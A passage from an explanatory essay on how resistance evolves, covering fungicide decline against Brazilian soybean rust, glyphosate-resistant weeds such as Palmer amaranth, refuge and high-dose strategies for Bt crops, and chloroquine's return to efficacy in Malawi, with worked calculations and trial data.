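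Dalla Lana and colleagues describe the mixtures as more stable than tebuconazole and azoxystrobin alone. The mixtures did lose fewer percentage points of control, but mainly because they started higher. The rust ratio for azoxystrobin + cyproconazole grew by 14% a year, faster than for either ingredient alone. This is roughly what we would expect if the two ingredients act independently and both are weakening, because their yearly losses then add up.

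### What a trend over years can show

The coefficient for year captures everything that changed over the decade and affected the products, of which resistance is only one candidate.

Disease pressure is another factor. Comparing sprayed with unsprayed plots in the same trial removes part of its effect, since a bad rust year affects both. But two sprays protect a crop for a limited time, so the percentage controlled may still fall in a severe epidemic. Later results from the network suggest that it does. Single-ingredient fungicides generally did better in 2024–25, when rust pressure was low, than in the next season, according to the network's latest report, *Eficácia de fungicidas para o controle da ferrugem-asiática da soja* (Godoy, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). Researchers also added a third or fourth spray in 52 of the 250 trials, mainly where conditions strongly favoured rust, and the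 regression did not adjust for this.

The mix of trial sites may also have changed. Barro, Alves and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of dual and triple fungicide premixes for managing soybean rust*, analysed 177 trials from the next six seasons and found that most products worked better in the south-east than in the north-west. If the earlier trials had gradually moved north-west, average control would have fallen without any change in the fungus. Dalla Lana and colleagues did not include region in their regression.

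Changes in formulation are the least convincing of the rival explanations. Researchers changed the oils they added to some mixtures, but three products became less effective without any such change. They never added oil to tebuconazole or cyproconazole, and they used the same oil at the same rate with azoxystrobin throughout. Pyraclostrobin + epoxiconazole also declined, even though researchers started adding oil to it after its first season.

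The intervals in the table are also probably too narrow, because trials in the same season share much of their weather and the published model has no term for this. As a result, 250 trials over ten seasons contain less information about a trend than 250 independent observations would. Dalla Lana and colleagues argue that weather can't explain the decline because it varies randomly from season to season. This argument is weak, since ten random seasons can easily drift in one direction, but a drift large enough to take tebuconazole from 78% to 18% is much less likely.

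The best answer to all these objections is to compare the products with one another. Weather, sites and late planting should affect every product in a trial roughly equally. Yet tebuconazole lost at least 13% a year by its confidence interval, while trifloxystrobin + prothioconazole lost at most 9%. Barro and colleagues found a sharper contrast. Azoxystrobin + benzovindiflupyr, a strobilurin with a new SDHI, gave 84% control in 2014–15 and 48% in 2019–20. Picoxystrobin + cyproconazole, tested in the same network over the same seasons, stayed at about 56%. A change in weather or sites is unlikely to have nearly halved one product's control and left the other's unchanged. Four-spray trials were also concentrated in the last two seasons, which should have helped the declining product. Its 84% control in 2014–15 also shows that rust had not simply become harder to control with any fungicide.

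### Evidence from the fungus

Laboratory tests avoid variation in weather and sites because researchers expose samples of the fungus to measured doses under fixed conditions. In samples from the 2010 season, reduced sensitivity to tebuconazole and other azoles was associated with mutations in *CYP51*, the gene for the enzyme that azoles block. Some samples also had an overactive copy of the gene. Researchers found F129L, a mutation linked to strobilurin resistance, in samples from 2012–13, and it was more frequent the following season.

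These findings also help explain why some products declined less than others. F129L gives only partial resistance, and Barro and colleagues report that it weakens azoxystrobin and pyraclostrobin more than trifloxystrobin. Prothioconazole, the azole in the mixture whose efficacy did not decline significantly, was more active than older azoles against samples collected between 2008 and 2011.

The evidence for selection is most direct for SDHIs. Researchers found a mutation in the SDHI target in 2015–16 but found none in samples from before these fungicides went on sale. In several field trials, the mutation was also more common in plots treated with SDHIs than in unsprayed plots. Plots in the same field have the same weather and receive much the same spores, so spraying probably caused the difference. Muller (2021) reports that continuous and intensive fungicide use has selected for reduced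 sensitivity to all three classes, and *CYP51* mutations were present in samples from different soybean regions.

The published laboratory tests begin partway through the decline. Field trials had already shown tebuconazole becoming less effective in 2006–07, several years before researchers collected the samples with the *CYP51* mutations. Laboratory monitoring began in 2005, but the results were still unpublished at the time of the meta-analysis. The published tests therefore can't show how much of the decline resistance caused, but together with the differences between products, they make resistance very likely to be the main cause.

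This decline was unexpected given the record of other rusts. *Role of Fungicide Applications on the Integrated Management of Wheat Stripe Rust* cites the view that azoles and strobilurins had remained effective against rust fungi in general while becoming less effective against other crop diseases.

### Many small steps or one large one

Azoles lose effectiveness against soybean rust gradually, as new combinations of mutations spread. Stilgenbauer, Simões and colleagues (2023), in *New CYP51-genotypes in Phakopsora pachyrhizi have different effects on DMI sensitivity*, grew samples of the fungus from single spores and found nine *CYP51* mutations in various combinations. Most of the team worked for BASF, which makes fungicides. The combinations differed in how much they protected the fungus from each azole. When the team treated a mixed population, different azoles favored different combinations.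 A fungus that tolerates one azole may therefore still be vulnerable to another.

Strobilurins can fail much more abruptly. In many fungi, a single mutation in the fungicides' target, G143A, gives complete resistance, and average efficacy then collapses late and suddenly, as in the earlier worked example. The mutation appears to be lethal to soybean rust, which has probably prevented a sudden loss of efficacy in Brazilian soybeans. The fungus that causes septoria leaf blotch in wheat can survive with the mutation. *Metyltetraprole, a novel putative complex III inhibitor, targets known QoI‐resistant strains* reports that only two of 30 strains collected from European fields in 2015 were still sensitive to the strobilurin azoxystrobin.

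An average over past seasons misleads in both cases, for different reasons. If the loss is gradual, the average describes roughly the middle of the period. Tebuconazole's average control over ten seasons was 58%, with a confidence interval from 55% to 61%, but its estimated control in the latest season was 18%. More trials from the same seasons would have narrowed the interval around 58% without bringing it closer to 18%. Tebuconazole had also gone from the best of the three single fungicides to the worst, but their averages, all between 56% and 62%, make them look interchangeable.

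If a fungicide loses its effect abruptly, its average control may not match the control seen in any season. Suppose it gives 90% control for eight seasons and 10% for the next two. The average is 74%. Fitting a straight line doesn't help much, because the line gives 39% for the final season, nearly four times the real figure.

Dalla Lana and colleagues' regression has a milder form of this problem. It assumes that each product's rust ratio grew at a constant yearly rate, so it cannot show whether the decline was steady. Their season-by-season data suggest that it wasn't, since the efficacy of tebuconazole and cyproconazole fell steeply after 2010. The latest seasons are therefore more useful than the average for choosing a fungicide. For the two products that had declined, Barro and colleagues calculated profit from the yield gain estimated for the final season. On that basis, azoxystrobin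 + benzovindiflupyr had a median profit of $55–73 per hectare, depending on the region, compared with $186–231 for the best product.

### Newer mixtures and multi-site fungicides

According to Machado, azoles alone lost efficacy first, followed by mixtures of azoles with strobilurins, and then mixtures of strobilurins with SDHIs. The review *Fungicide resistance in the Brazilian tropical agroecosystem* shows that resistance to all three fungicide classes became more common in soybean rust between 2013 and 2023.

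Mixtures of all three classes have lasted better so far. In Barro and colleagues' analysis, a triple mixture of the SDHI bixafen with trifloxystrobin and prothioconazole gave about 76% control in both 2016–17 and 2019–20. The mixture also contains more trifloxystrobin and prothioconazole than the older product did, so bixafen may not be the reason.

Trifloxystrobin + prothioconazole, the one mixture that had held up until 2014, shows how a slow loss can escape notice. Barro and colleagues again found no significant decline. But its control, as estimated from the two regressions, was 80% in 2008–09, 77% in 2013–14, 74% in 2014–15 and 69% in 2019–20. Each analysis covered too few seasons to distinguish a loss of about 3% a year from none, and the later trials mostly used three sprays instead of two, which may have hidden some of the loss.

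In 2025–26 the network ran 21 trials, most of them with four sprays. Control by registered products ranged from 62% to 80%. The best treatment combined a triple mixture (the SDHI impirfluxam plus prothioconazole and trifloxystrobin) with mancozeb, a multi-site fungicide. Multi-site fungicides disrupt many processes in the fungus, so a single mutation is unlikely to make the fungus resistant. Adding mancozeb raised the triple mixture's control from 70% to 80% and its yield from 3,450 to 3,718 kilograms per hectare, compared with 2,548 in unsprayed plots.

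The network also tests single ingredients, to detect changes in the fungus that a mixture might conceal. Three ingredients that each control only 40% of the rust would together control 78% if they acted independently, so a mixture can still look good when all its parts are weak. The 2025–26 results for single ingredients were poor:

| Class | Control of rust in 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| Azoles | tebuconazole 48%, prothioconazole 41%, cyproconazole 19% |
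| Strobilurins | trifloxystrobin 35%, metominostrobin 31%, azoxystrobin 22% |
| SDHIs | fluxapyroxad 38%, bixafen 25% |
| Multi-site and other fungicides | fluazinam 52%, chlorothalonil 50%, mancozeb 49%, copper oxychloride 40% |

Tebuconazole was the worst of the three single fungicides in 2013–14 and still trailed prothioconazole in 2021–22, but it now does better than prothioconazole. The number of sprays has doubled in most trials, so tebuconazole's rise from 18% to 48% is not good evidence that the fungus has regained sensitivity. The change in ranking is more informative, since both azoles were in the same trials. Godoy and colleagues attribute it to V130A, one of the newer *CYP51* mutations, but they inferred the mutation's presence from the field results and did not report sequencing the gene at the trial sites. They recommend rotating products that contain the two azoles.

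Researchers in the trials spray the same product several times in a row so that they can compare products. This goes against the network's advice on resistance, in which Godoy and colleagues tell farmers to use a product no more than twice in succession and to limit SDHIs to two sprays. Brazilian authorities have used the yearly results to suspend fungicides that no longer control rust well enough.

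## Bt crops and glyphosate-tolerant crops: resistance with and without a plan to delay it

In 1996 American farmers began planting two kinds of genetically engineered crop on a commercial scale. Bt crops, mainly corn and cotton, carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make proteins that kill some of the insects that eat the crops. Glyphosate-tolerant crops survive glyphosate, a herbicide that kills almost all other plants, so a farmer can spray a whole field to kill the weeds without killing the crop.

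Regulators planned for resistance to Bt from the start. *Extended Sentinel Monitoring of Helicoverpa zea Resistance to Cry and Vip3Aa Toxins* explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) values the Bt proteins as a public good and requires a resistance management plan before it registers a Bt crop. The main part of the plan is a refuge of plants without the Bt genes. Glyphosate-tolerant crops had no equivalent plan. Glyphosate had been on sale since 1974 without a confirmed case of a resistant weed, and some scientists concluded that resistance was unlikely. Today 62 weed species are resistant to it.

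### The argument that weeds would not become resistant

In *Perspectives on Glyphosate Resistance*, Bradshaw, Padgette and colleagues (1997) were optimistic. All four authors worked for Monsanto, which sold glyphosate and had developed crops that tolerate it. They noted that glyphosate had long been used extensively without a verified case of resistance in the field, and thought the way it works might explain this.

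Glyphosate blocks EPSPS, an enzyme plants need to make certain amino acids, by taking the place of a molecule the enzyme normally binds. A mutation that kept glyphosate out would tend to keep that molecule out too, so the weed would grow poorly. Plants also have little ability to break glyphosate down, and it does not stay active in the soil. Researchers developing tolerant crops had tried to select resistant plants and cell cultures, sometimes using chemicals that cause mutations, with only limited success. Bradshaw and colleagues thought weeds were unlikely to develop resistance more easily under normal field conditions.

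Other evidence also suggested that glyphosate resistance would be rare. Alcántara‐de la Cruz, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty years of glyphosate‐resistant crops and weeds*, report that scientists had estimated the frequency of resistant EPSPS gene variants at about one in 20 million. In an experiment on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small laboratory plant, induced mutations gave resistance to two other herbicides at a rate of about one in 30,000, but never to glyphosate.

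Jonathan Gressel disagreed at the time. *Weeds could develop resistance to Roundup*, a 1997 article in the newspaper Green Left, reported that his review of the data had found fewer constraints on resistance than people had thought, and that many experts were dismissing resistance management as unnecessary.

By then, glyphosate-resistant rigid ryegrass had already appeared in Australia. Researchers reported it in 1996, and Iowa State University Extension's *Status and concerns for glyphosate resistance* places it in an orchard. Bradshaw and colleagues list a 1996 conference paper on glyphosate resistance in annual ryegrass among their references, so they presumably knew of such a report but did not count it as verified.

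### What twenty years of light use could not show

Before 1996, farmers couldn't spray glyphosate on a growing crop without killing the crop, so they used it before planting, in orchards and on roadsides. Many of the weeds in a soybean or corn field were never exposed to it, and a plough or another herbicide could kill those that survived it.

In *The impact of glyphosate-tolerant crops on the use of other herbicides*, Shaner (2000) noted a major fall in the use of other herbicides and expected glyphosate-tolerant soybeans to cover 60–80% of the American soybean area by 2001. By 2015, around 90% of American soybeans, cotton and corn were glyphosate-tolerant. This rapid change made weeds that survived glyphosate much less likely to be killed by anything else.

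The formula for the odds of resistance shows how much the share of weeds sprayed matters. Suppose that glyphosate kills 95% of the susceptible weeds it reaches and 20% of the resistant ones, and that one weed in ten million is resistant at the start. If farmers spray a random 10% of the weeds each year, the relative fitness of resistant weeds is

w = (1 − 0.1 × 0.20) / (1 − 0.1 × 0.95) = 1.08

After 20 years, resistance has risen from one in ten million to one in two million, a change nobody would notice. Resistance would take about 200 years to reach half the population. If farmers spray 90% of the weeds instead, w is 5.7 and resistance reaches half the population in just over nine years.

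In this example, 20 years without visible resistance is what we would expect under light use whether resistance was impossible or merely slow. The record was accurate, but it could not distinguish between these possibilities, and the difference between them only mattered once farmers sprayed nearly everything. (The 10% and 90% are illustrative, and the calculation ignores seeds that lie dormant in the soil for years, which slow the process down.)

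Even if the estimate of one in 20 million is right, resistant plants can be common across a farming region while being too rare to see in a laboratory. Each plant has two copies of the gene, so about one plant in ten million would carry a resistant variant. At 100 weed seedlings per square metre, another illustrative figure, a hectare has a million seedlings and a 500-hectare farm has about 50 resistant ones.

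Alcántara-de la Cruz and colleagues criticise the *Arabidopsis* experiment for other reasons. They call it naive to let one species stand for all weeds. The experiment also looked for changes in the enzyme, but a weed can resist glyphosate in other ways, such as by keeping it away from the enzyme. Strong resistance often builds up from several weak mechanisms, much as penicillin resistance did in gonorrhoea, so a search for strong resistance in a single step would miss it.

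Relative to the area treated, resistance to glyphosate has evolved at a low to moderate rate compared with resistance to other widely used herbicides. The optimists were right about that, but they wrongly inferred from a low rate per hectare that resistance would not matter on hundreds of millions of hectares.

Glyphosate can also select heavily for resistant weeds where no tolerant crops are grown, as it did in the Australian orchard. *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* counts 21 glyphosate-resistant weed species in Australia, which grows relatively few tolerant crops, and 18 in the United States. Orchards, vineyards and other perennial crops account for 18% of the situations in which scientists have reported resistance worldwide. Repeated spraying with little other weed control seems to be enough to produce resistance.

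### Palmer amaranth

Weed scientists mentioned Palmer amaranth (*Amaranthus palmeri*), a pigweed, only occasionally until the early 2000s. A glyphosate-resistant population was reported in Georgia in 2005, and the species soon became one of the most troublesome weeds in American row crops, according to *Resistance profile of glufosinate resistant Palmer amaranth accessions and herbicide options* (2025).

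The Georgia plants became resistant through gene amplification, an increase in the number of copies of a gene. *The unique genomic landscape surrounding the EPSPS gene* describes a more than hundredfold increase, with the copies spread throughout the genome. The extra copies let the plant make more of the enzyme than a normal dose of glyphosate can block. Bradshaw and colleagues had argued that an altered enzyme would probably work less well, but amplification avoids this problem because it does not require a change to the enzyme.

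The number of EPSPS gene copies varies. *Raman Spectroscopy Can Distinguish Glyphosate-Susceptible and -Resistant Palmer Amaranth (Amaranthus palmeri)* reports 86 to 116 copies in three resistant populations from Texas, compared with one in susceptible plants. These populations were 11 to 36 times as resistant to glyphosate as the susceptible plants. *Identification of Genetic Elements Associated with EPSPS Gene Amplification* found no sequence differences between the non-coding stretches of the amplified copies. Copies gather mutations over time, so the amplification was probably recent.

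Scientists already knew that glyphosate could select for amplification of the EPSPS gene. Bradshaw and colleagues cite papers from 1991 and 1992 on such amplification in cultured tobacco and carrot cells, but they considered such intense selection unlikely in the field. They may have been right under the field conditions of the time, but near-universal spraying brought selection in the field closer to what cells had faced in the laboratory.

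Amplification has since turned up in Europe. *Analysis of multiple‐herbicide resistant Amaranthus palmeri populations from Spain* found 13 to 123 copies of the gene in resistant plants and attributed them to DNA introduced from America. In this case, resistance had already evolved before it reached Spain, and farmers' spraying only had to spread it.

Heap (2026), in *International Survey of Herbicide-Resistant Weeds*, gives the number of species with glyphosate resistance by year:

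| Year | Resistant species |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 0 |
| 1996 | 1 |
| 2000 | 3 |
| 2005 | 14 |
| 2010 | 25 |
| 2015 | 39 |
| 2020 | 56 |
| 2025 | 62 |

The count of glyphosate-resistant weed species was still 62 in June 2026. The slowdown since 2020 is weak evidence that the problem is easing, because each species counts only once, and Alcántara-de la Cruz and colleagues think that most of the exposed species capable of becoming resistant have already done so. Palmer amaranth, for example, adds one to the count but accounts for 55 of the 386 reports of glyphosate resistance from different places. Resistant Palmer amaranth, waterhemp and marestail now affect most of the American land under corn, cotton and soybeans.

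Weeds have become resistant to other herbicides that farmers switched to. Of the 386 reports, 117 involve weeds that also resist at least one herbicide with a different mode of action. Many farmers came to rely on glufosinate as the last dependable spray for broadleaf weeds in a growing crop. AgWeb's *End of an Era?* reports that glufosinate-resistant waterhemp has been confirmed in Illinois and is suspected in at least six other states.

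### How a high dose and a refuge work together

Forecasts for Bt crops were much gloomier. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (2025), by the University of Arizona entomologist Bruce Tabashnik, cites models from 1997 in which pests became resistant in as few as three years. The strategy meant to prevent such early resistance relies on a feature of insect genetics that the simple formula for the odds leaves out.

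An insect has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Suppose a single gene determines resistance, and r is the resistant version, or allele. While r is rare, almost every insect that carries it has only one copy, because an insect with two must inherit r from both parents. If the Bt plants make enough toxin to kill insects with one copy, resistance is recessive, meaning it protects only insects with two copies.

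A few insects with two copies of r will survive on the Bt plants. The refuge produces many susceptible adults nearby, so each resistant survivor will almost certainly mate with one of them. All their offspring have one copy, and those that feed on Bt plants die.

Take one million larvae, with r making up 0.1% of the copies of the gene. If mating is random, the larvae divide as follows.

| | No copies of r | One copy | Two copies |
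|---|---|---|---|
| All larvae | 998,001 | 1,998 | 1 |
| On Bt plants (90%) | 898,201 | 1,798 | 0.9 |
| In the refuge (10%) | 99,800 | 200 | 0.1 |

If every larva in the refuge survives, as does every larva with two copies of r, the refuge contributes about 200 copies of r. The 0.9 survivors on Bt plants (an average over many such fields) contribute 1.8. The survivors have about 200,002 copies of the gene in total, so the frequency of r is 201.8/200,002, or 0.101%. The frequency has hardly changed, although the crop killed nearly 90% of the pests.

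If insects with one copy survive on Bt plants, 1,798 more copies of r pass to the next generation. The frequency becomes 2,000/203,598, or 0.98%, almost ten times what it was. Continuing the calculation gives the number of generations until r passes 50%:

| Refuge | If insects with one copy die on Bt plants | If they survive |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 48 | 3 |
| 10% | about 118 | 4 |
| 25% | about 340 | 6 |
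| 70% | about 2,350 | 23 |

For a pest with five generations a year, a 10% refuge would therefore delay resistance for more than 23 years in one case and less than one year in the other.

The high dose works only with a refuge. If all the plants were Bt, only insects with two copies of the resistance gene would survive, and all their offspring would be resistant. Only one larva in a million has two copies in the example, but a large region may have billions of larvae.

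The refuge works so well with recessive resistance because r gives little advantage while it is rare. Only larvae with two copies survive on Bt plants, and their share is the frequency of r squared. With a 10% refuge, the frequency p therefore rises by about 9p² per generation while r is rare, where 9 is the ratio of Bt plants to refuge plants. When p is 0.1%, the rise is less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Resistance that works with one copy spreads more like the earlier worked example, in which the odds multiply by a fixed factor each generation. Here the factor starts at about 1 divided by the refuge share, or 10 for a 10% refuge.

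The dose has to be very high. EPA's standard is that the plant must kill at least 99.99% of susceptible insects, because if some fully susceptible insects survive, insects with one copy of r will probably survive more often (Tabashnik and Carrière, 2017). A more direct standard is that the dominance of resistance, h, must be below 0.05. This measure runs from 0, if one copy of r gives no protection, to 1, if one copy protects as well as two.

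Even 0.05 is not especially safe in this example. If 5% of the one-copy larvae on Bt plants survived, the frequency of r would be 0.146% after one generation and would pass 50% after 13 generations rather than about 118. It would take longer if r started at a lower frequency or reduced its carriers' fitness in the refuge. The calculation assumes that adults from the two kinds of plant mate freely, which they may not if the refuge is far away.

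### The record after 25 years

In their reviews, Tabashnik, Carrière and their colleagues count each pest species' response to one Bt protein in one country as a case. A case is practical resistance if more than half of the insects in at least one population are resistant and the crop protects less well in the field. It is an early warning if there is a statistically significant, genetically based fall in susceptibility without reported loss of efficacy. The 2023 figures come from *Global patterns of insect resistance to transgenic Bt crops* (Tabashnik, Fabrick and Carrière, 2023).

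| Review | Cases | Practical resistance | Early warning | No decrease in susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 36 | 16 | 3 | 17 |
| 2023 | 73 | 26 | 17 | 30 |

In 2005, there were three cases of practical resistance to Bt crops. Tabashnik's January 2025 update covered 80 cases, 30 of them with practical resistance. That September, Tabashnik and Carrière (2025) put the number of cases with practical resistance at 31 or more in *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids*.

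Some of the increase came from wider planting. The 2017 review found 2.3 new cases of practical resistance per 10 million hectares of Bt crops in the first decade and 2.0 in the second. But insects also became resistant sooner to crops introduced later, partly because insects resistant to one protein often had some resistance to the next. These counts probably miss recent cases, because an average of 3.4 years passed between sampling resistant insects and publishing the result.

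Recessive inheritance made a large difference to whether pests evolved resistance. Where the data allowed a judgement, the plants met the high-dose standard in nine of the 13 cases with no decrease in susceptibility, and in none of the 17 with practical resistance or early warning. Tabashnik and Carrière report a p-value below 0.0001 for this, which overstates the evidence because it treats the cases as independent. The 16 cases of practical resistance in that review involved only seven species, and cross-resistance between proteins contributed to five of the cases. Still, if the dose didn't matter, it would be hard to explain why the plants met the standard in none of those 17 cases.

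Fitness costs, the disadvantages resistant insects have on non-Bt plants, also seem to delay resistance. In *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, Carrière and Tabashnik (2023) found practical resistance more often where these costs were smaller and resistant insects survived better on Bt plants.

Glyphosate had no resistance plan and failed, but that doesn't show that planning worked for Bt crops, because weeds and insects differ too much. In the 16 cases of practical resistance to Bt crops, evidence of resistance appeared an average of 5.2 years after farmers in the region first planted the crop, while glyphosate was used for 22 years before the first resistant weed appeared. A refuge might also have done little against Palmer amaranth, since extra gene copies probably help a plant that inherits them from only one parent. Better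 evidence comes from comparing Bt crops with one another.

### Large and small refuges

Australia and the United States both introduced cotton with the Bt protein Cry1Ac in 1996. The cotton did not deliver a high dose to the *Helicoverpa* bollworms in either country. Australia required a 70% refuge, and its two bollworm species were still susceptible in 2004, when it switched completely to cotton with two Bt proteins. Both species remained susceptible to the two proteins. The United States required a refuge of at least 4%, and its bollworm, *Helicoverpa zea*, was resistant to Cry1Ac by 2002 and later to both proteins.

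The difference in refuge size is probably somewhat smaller in practice, because the American pest also eats other plants. By one estimate, its effective refuge in Arkansas and Mississippi is 39%. The species also differ, and American farmers grew one-protein and two-protein cotton side by side from 2003 to 2010, which let the insects become resistant to one protein at a time. The outcomes agree with the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the refuge.

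Pink bollworm (*Pectinophora gossypiella*), a moth whose larvae feed mainly on cotton, gives a better comparison because the species is the same. *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* (Tabashnik and Carrière, 2019) compares the United States, China and India, the world's three largest cotton producers.

Farmers in Arizona planted refuges for the first ten years of Bt cotton, and pink bollworm did not become resistant, although resistance had seemed likely there. The moth has five generations a year in Arizona, and Bt cotton has covered more than half of the cotton area since 1997. Researchers had also bred resistant moths in the laboratory, which showed that the species had variants that selection could favor. The corn borer may have lacked variants resistant to DDT.

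From 2006, a programme in Arizona released sterile moths instead. A resistant moth that mates with a sterile one leaves no offspring, so the sterile moths replaced the refuge without adding to the pest population. The programme had released 11.4 billion moths by 2014. From 2010 to 2018, inspectors found no larvae in 86,413 cotton bolls, and the US Department of Agriculture declared the pest eradicated in 2018. Tabashnik estimates that farmers saved $192 million from 2014 to 2019.

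In China, resistance to Cry1Ac rose while refuges were scarce and then fell. Farmers in the Yangtze River Valley had begun planting second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and non-Bt cotton, apparently to save money in the short term rather than to slow resistance. A first-generation plant has one copy of the Bt gene, so a quarter of its offspring have none, and these plants formed a 25% refuge within every field. The 2017 review cites 11 years of monitoring in six provinces, which suggests that these refuges delayed or even reversed resistance.

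In India, refuges of non-Bt cotton were scarce, and within ten years pink bollworm became resistant to cotton that produces both Cry1Ac and Cry2Ab. Farmers there now need other methods, including a shorter cotton season and destroying what is left of the crop after harvest. The three countries also differ in climate, seed and farm size, but the rise and fall of resistance within China makes it more likely that the refuges mattered.

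### Why farmers plant too few refuge plants

A farmer who plants a refuge bears any extra pest damage on that land, while neighbours share the benefit of slower resistance. In Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025), the economist Hennessy says that each farmer ignores the harm that rising resistance does to others.

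But Hennessy adds that many farmers use the Bt trait more than is profitable even for themselves. The research he was describing used 12 years of field trials and seed data from ten Corn Belt states, and it estimated the cost to farmers at $1.6 billion, according to Beckwith in *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt*. If Hennessy is right, better information about costs and benefits would help even without stronger enforcement. Refuges can also be profitable in the short term. American growers gained an estimated $4.3 billion from planting non-Bt corn refuges, because non-Bt seed is cheaper and Bt corn suppressed the European corn borer across whole regions.

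Since 2010, companies have also sold some Bt corn as bags of mixed Bt and non-Bt seed. Farmers who plant the mixture can't leave out the refuge, but caterpillars can crawl between plants. *Selection Behavior of the Beet Armyworm, Spodoptera exigua (Hübner) Between Bt Maize* recorded larvae moving up to 85 centimetres on non-Bt corn, far enough to reach neighbouring plants. A susceptible larva that leaves a non-Bt plant for a Bt one will probably die, so the refuge protects fewer susceptible insects. A larva with one copy of r may feed on both kinds of plant and take in too little toxin to kill it.

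### Several toxins in one plant

Most Bt corn and cotton in the United States now carries two or more traits that kill the same pest. These crops, called pyramids, are meant to delay resistance in the same way as drug combinations. If one insect in a million can survive each toxin, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in a trillion can survive both. The advantage largely disappears if many insects already resist one of the toxins.

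This seems to have happened with corn rootworms, beetles whose larvae eat corn roots and which cost American farmers $2 billion a year in lost yield. Some newer corn combines Bt proteins with RNA interference, in which the plant makes RNA that switches off a gene the insect needs. Tabashnik and Carrière (2025) analysed 998 values from 12 field studies from 2005 to 2023. Where rootworms resisted the Bt proteins, this corn suffered more root damage and more adult beetles emerged. Resistance to Bt did not seem to protect the beetles strongly against the RNA. The corn did worse because it now depended on the RNA trait, which was better at reducing the number of adults than at protecting the roots.

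The American bollworm *Helicoverpa zea*, also called the corn earworm, has practical resistance to the older Bt proteins in the southern United States, so only Vip3Aa still works well against it. It may also develop practical resistance to Vip3Aa. *Fitness costs associated with Vip3Aa resistance on various hosts in Helicoverpa zea* reports falling susceptibility and important resistance alleles in the field, but no practical resistance yet.

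Bt corn controlled the European corn borer in North America for more than 20 years without a report of resistance, one of the longest such successes. In 2018, researchers found borers resistant to the protein Cry1Fa in Nova Scotia, and later in Quebec and Manitoba. *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer* reports the first cases of resistance to two more proteins, Cry1Ab and Cry1A.105, in Canadian plots monitored between 2019 and 2023. It recommends closer surveillance, especially in regions that grow little Bt corn.

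## Malaria: a drug that worked again and bed nets that protected despite resistance

*Plasmodium* parasites cause malaria, and mosquitoes carry them from person to person. Africa had an estimated 265 million cases and 579,000 deaths in 2024, according to *Mapping the prevalence of molecular markers of Plasmodium falciparum artemisinin partial resistance*. Health services use drugs against the parasite and insecticides against the mosquito, and both organisms have evolved resistance. But two results do not fit a pattern of steady loss of effectiveness. In Malawi, a drug that had stopped working became effective again. In a study of five countries, bed nets protected children even where many mosquitoes survived the insecticide used on the nets.

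### Chloroquine's failure and return in Malawi

Chloroquine was for decades the main drug against *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite. *Malaria research and its influence on anti-malarial drug policy in Malawi* describes a 1984 study of young children at six sites in Malawi, in which chloroquine had failed to clear the parasites in 57% of cases by the seventh day. Malawi kept using it because it was cheaper and easier to obtain than the alternatives. By 1993 chloroquine was curing fewer than half of patients, and Malawi became the first African country to replace it nationwide, switching to sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine (SP), a pill that contains two drugs.

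Government clinics then gave out only SP, and chloroquine legally required a prescription, according to the review *Monitoring antimalarial drug resistance*. But private sellers still offered chloroquine, as *Azithromycin-chloroquine and the intermittent preventive treatment of malaria in pregnancy* notes.

*Reemergence of Chloroquine-Sensitive Plasmodium falciparum Malaria after Cessation of Chloroquine Use* (Kublin, Cortese and colleagues, 2003) tracked resistance in Blantyre, Malawi, using the 76T mutation in the parasite gene *pfcrt* as a marker. The share of infections with the marker fell from 85% in 1992 to 13% in 2000. By the earlier formula, the odds of resistance fell by about 37% a year. In neighbouring Zambia, where chloroquine was still the first-line drug, 92% of infections carried the marker in 1999, so the change of drug probably caused the fall in Malawi.

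In 2001 Kublin and colleagues also gave chloroquine to people who had parasites but no symptoms. It cleared all 63 infections, and the team found no parasites with the marker. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with only 63 infections the true failure rate could still be almost 5%. Adults who have had malaria many times are also partly immune and may clear parasites without a drug. *In-Vivo Efficacy of Chloroquine to Clear Asymptomatic Infections in Mozambican Adults* reports a later trial in which 12 of the 26 symptom-free men on placebo cleared their parasites within 72 hours.

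Sick children are a harder test of a drug because they have had less time to build up immunity. In *Return of chloroquine antimalarial efficacy in Malawi*, Laufer, Thesing and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 210 children in Blantyre with uncomplicated malaria to chloroquine or SP and followed them for 28 days. Treatment failed in one of the 80 children analysed in the chloroquine group and in 71 of the 87 in the SP group. Estimated efficacy was 99% for chloroquine (95% confidence interval 93 to 100) and 21% for SP (13 to 30).

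These figures leave out 43 of the 210 children, but the difference between the drugs is too large for that to matter much. If each group started with 105 children, and chloroquine failed in all of its missing children while SP cured all of its own, chloroquine would still have cured 75% and SP 32%.

Anyone who relied on the 1993 evidence in 2005 would therefore have chosen the wrong drug. The finding that chloroquine failed had gone out of date for the same reason as the earlier finding that it worked. People acted on each finding, and their choice of drug changed which parasites left more descendants.

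### Why susceptible parasites came back

Chloroquine resistance makes malaria parasites less fit when the drug is absent. The protein encoded by *pfcrt* sits in the compartment where the parasite digests haemoglobin, and the resistant form seems to impair digestion, leaving the parasite short of amino acids for growth. *Metabolic QTL Analysis Links Chloroquine Resistance in Plasmodium falciparum to Impaired Hemoglobin* describes a direct test in which researchers grew parasites that differed only in their version of *pfcrt* together without chloroquine. After 70 days, or about 35 generations, almost all the parasites were susceptible, whatever the starting mixture.

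That is far faster than the change in Malawi. If an even mixture became 99% susceptible in 35 generations, resistant parasites had a disadvantage of about 12% per generation. At that rate, the odds of resistance would fall as far in a week as they fell in a year in Blantyre. Resistant and susceptible parasites compete all the time in a flask, but in people they compete directly only when both infect the same person. Some patients in Malawi were also still taking chloroquine. So the experiment explains the direction of the change in Malawi but would have been a poor way to predict its speed.

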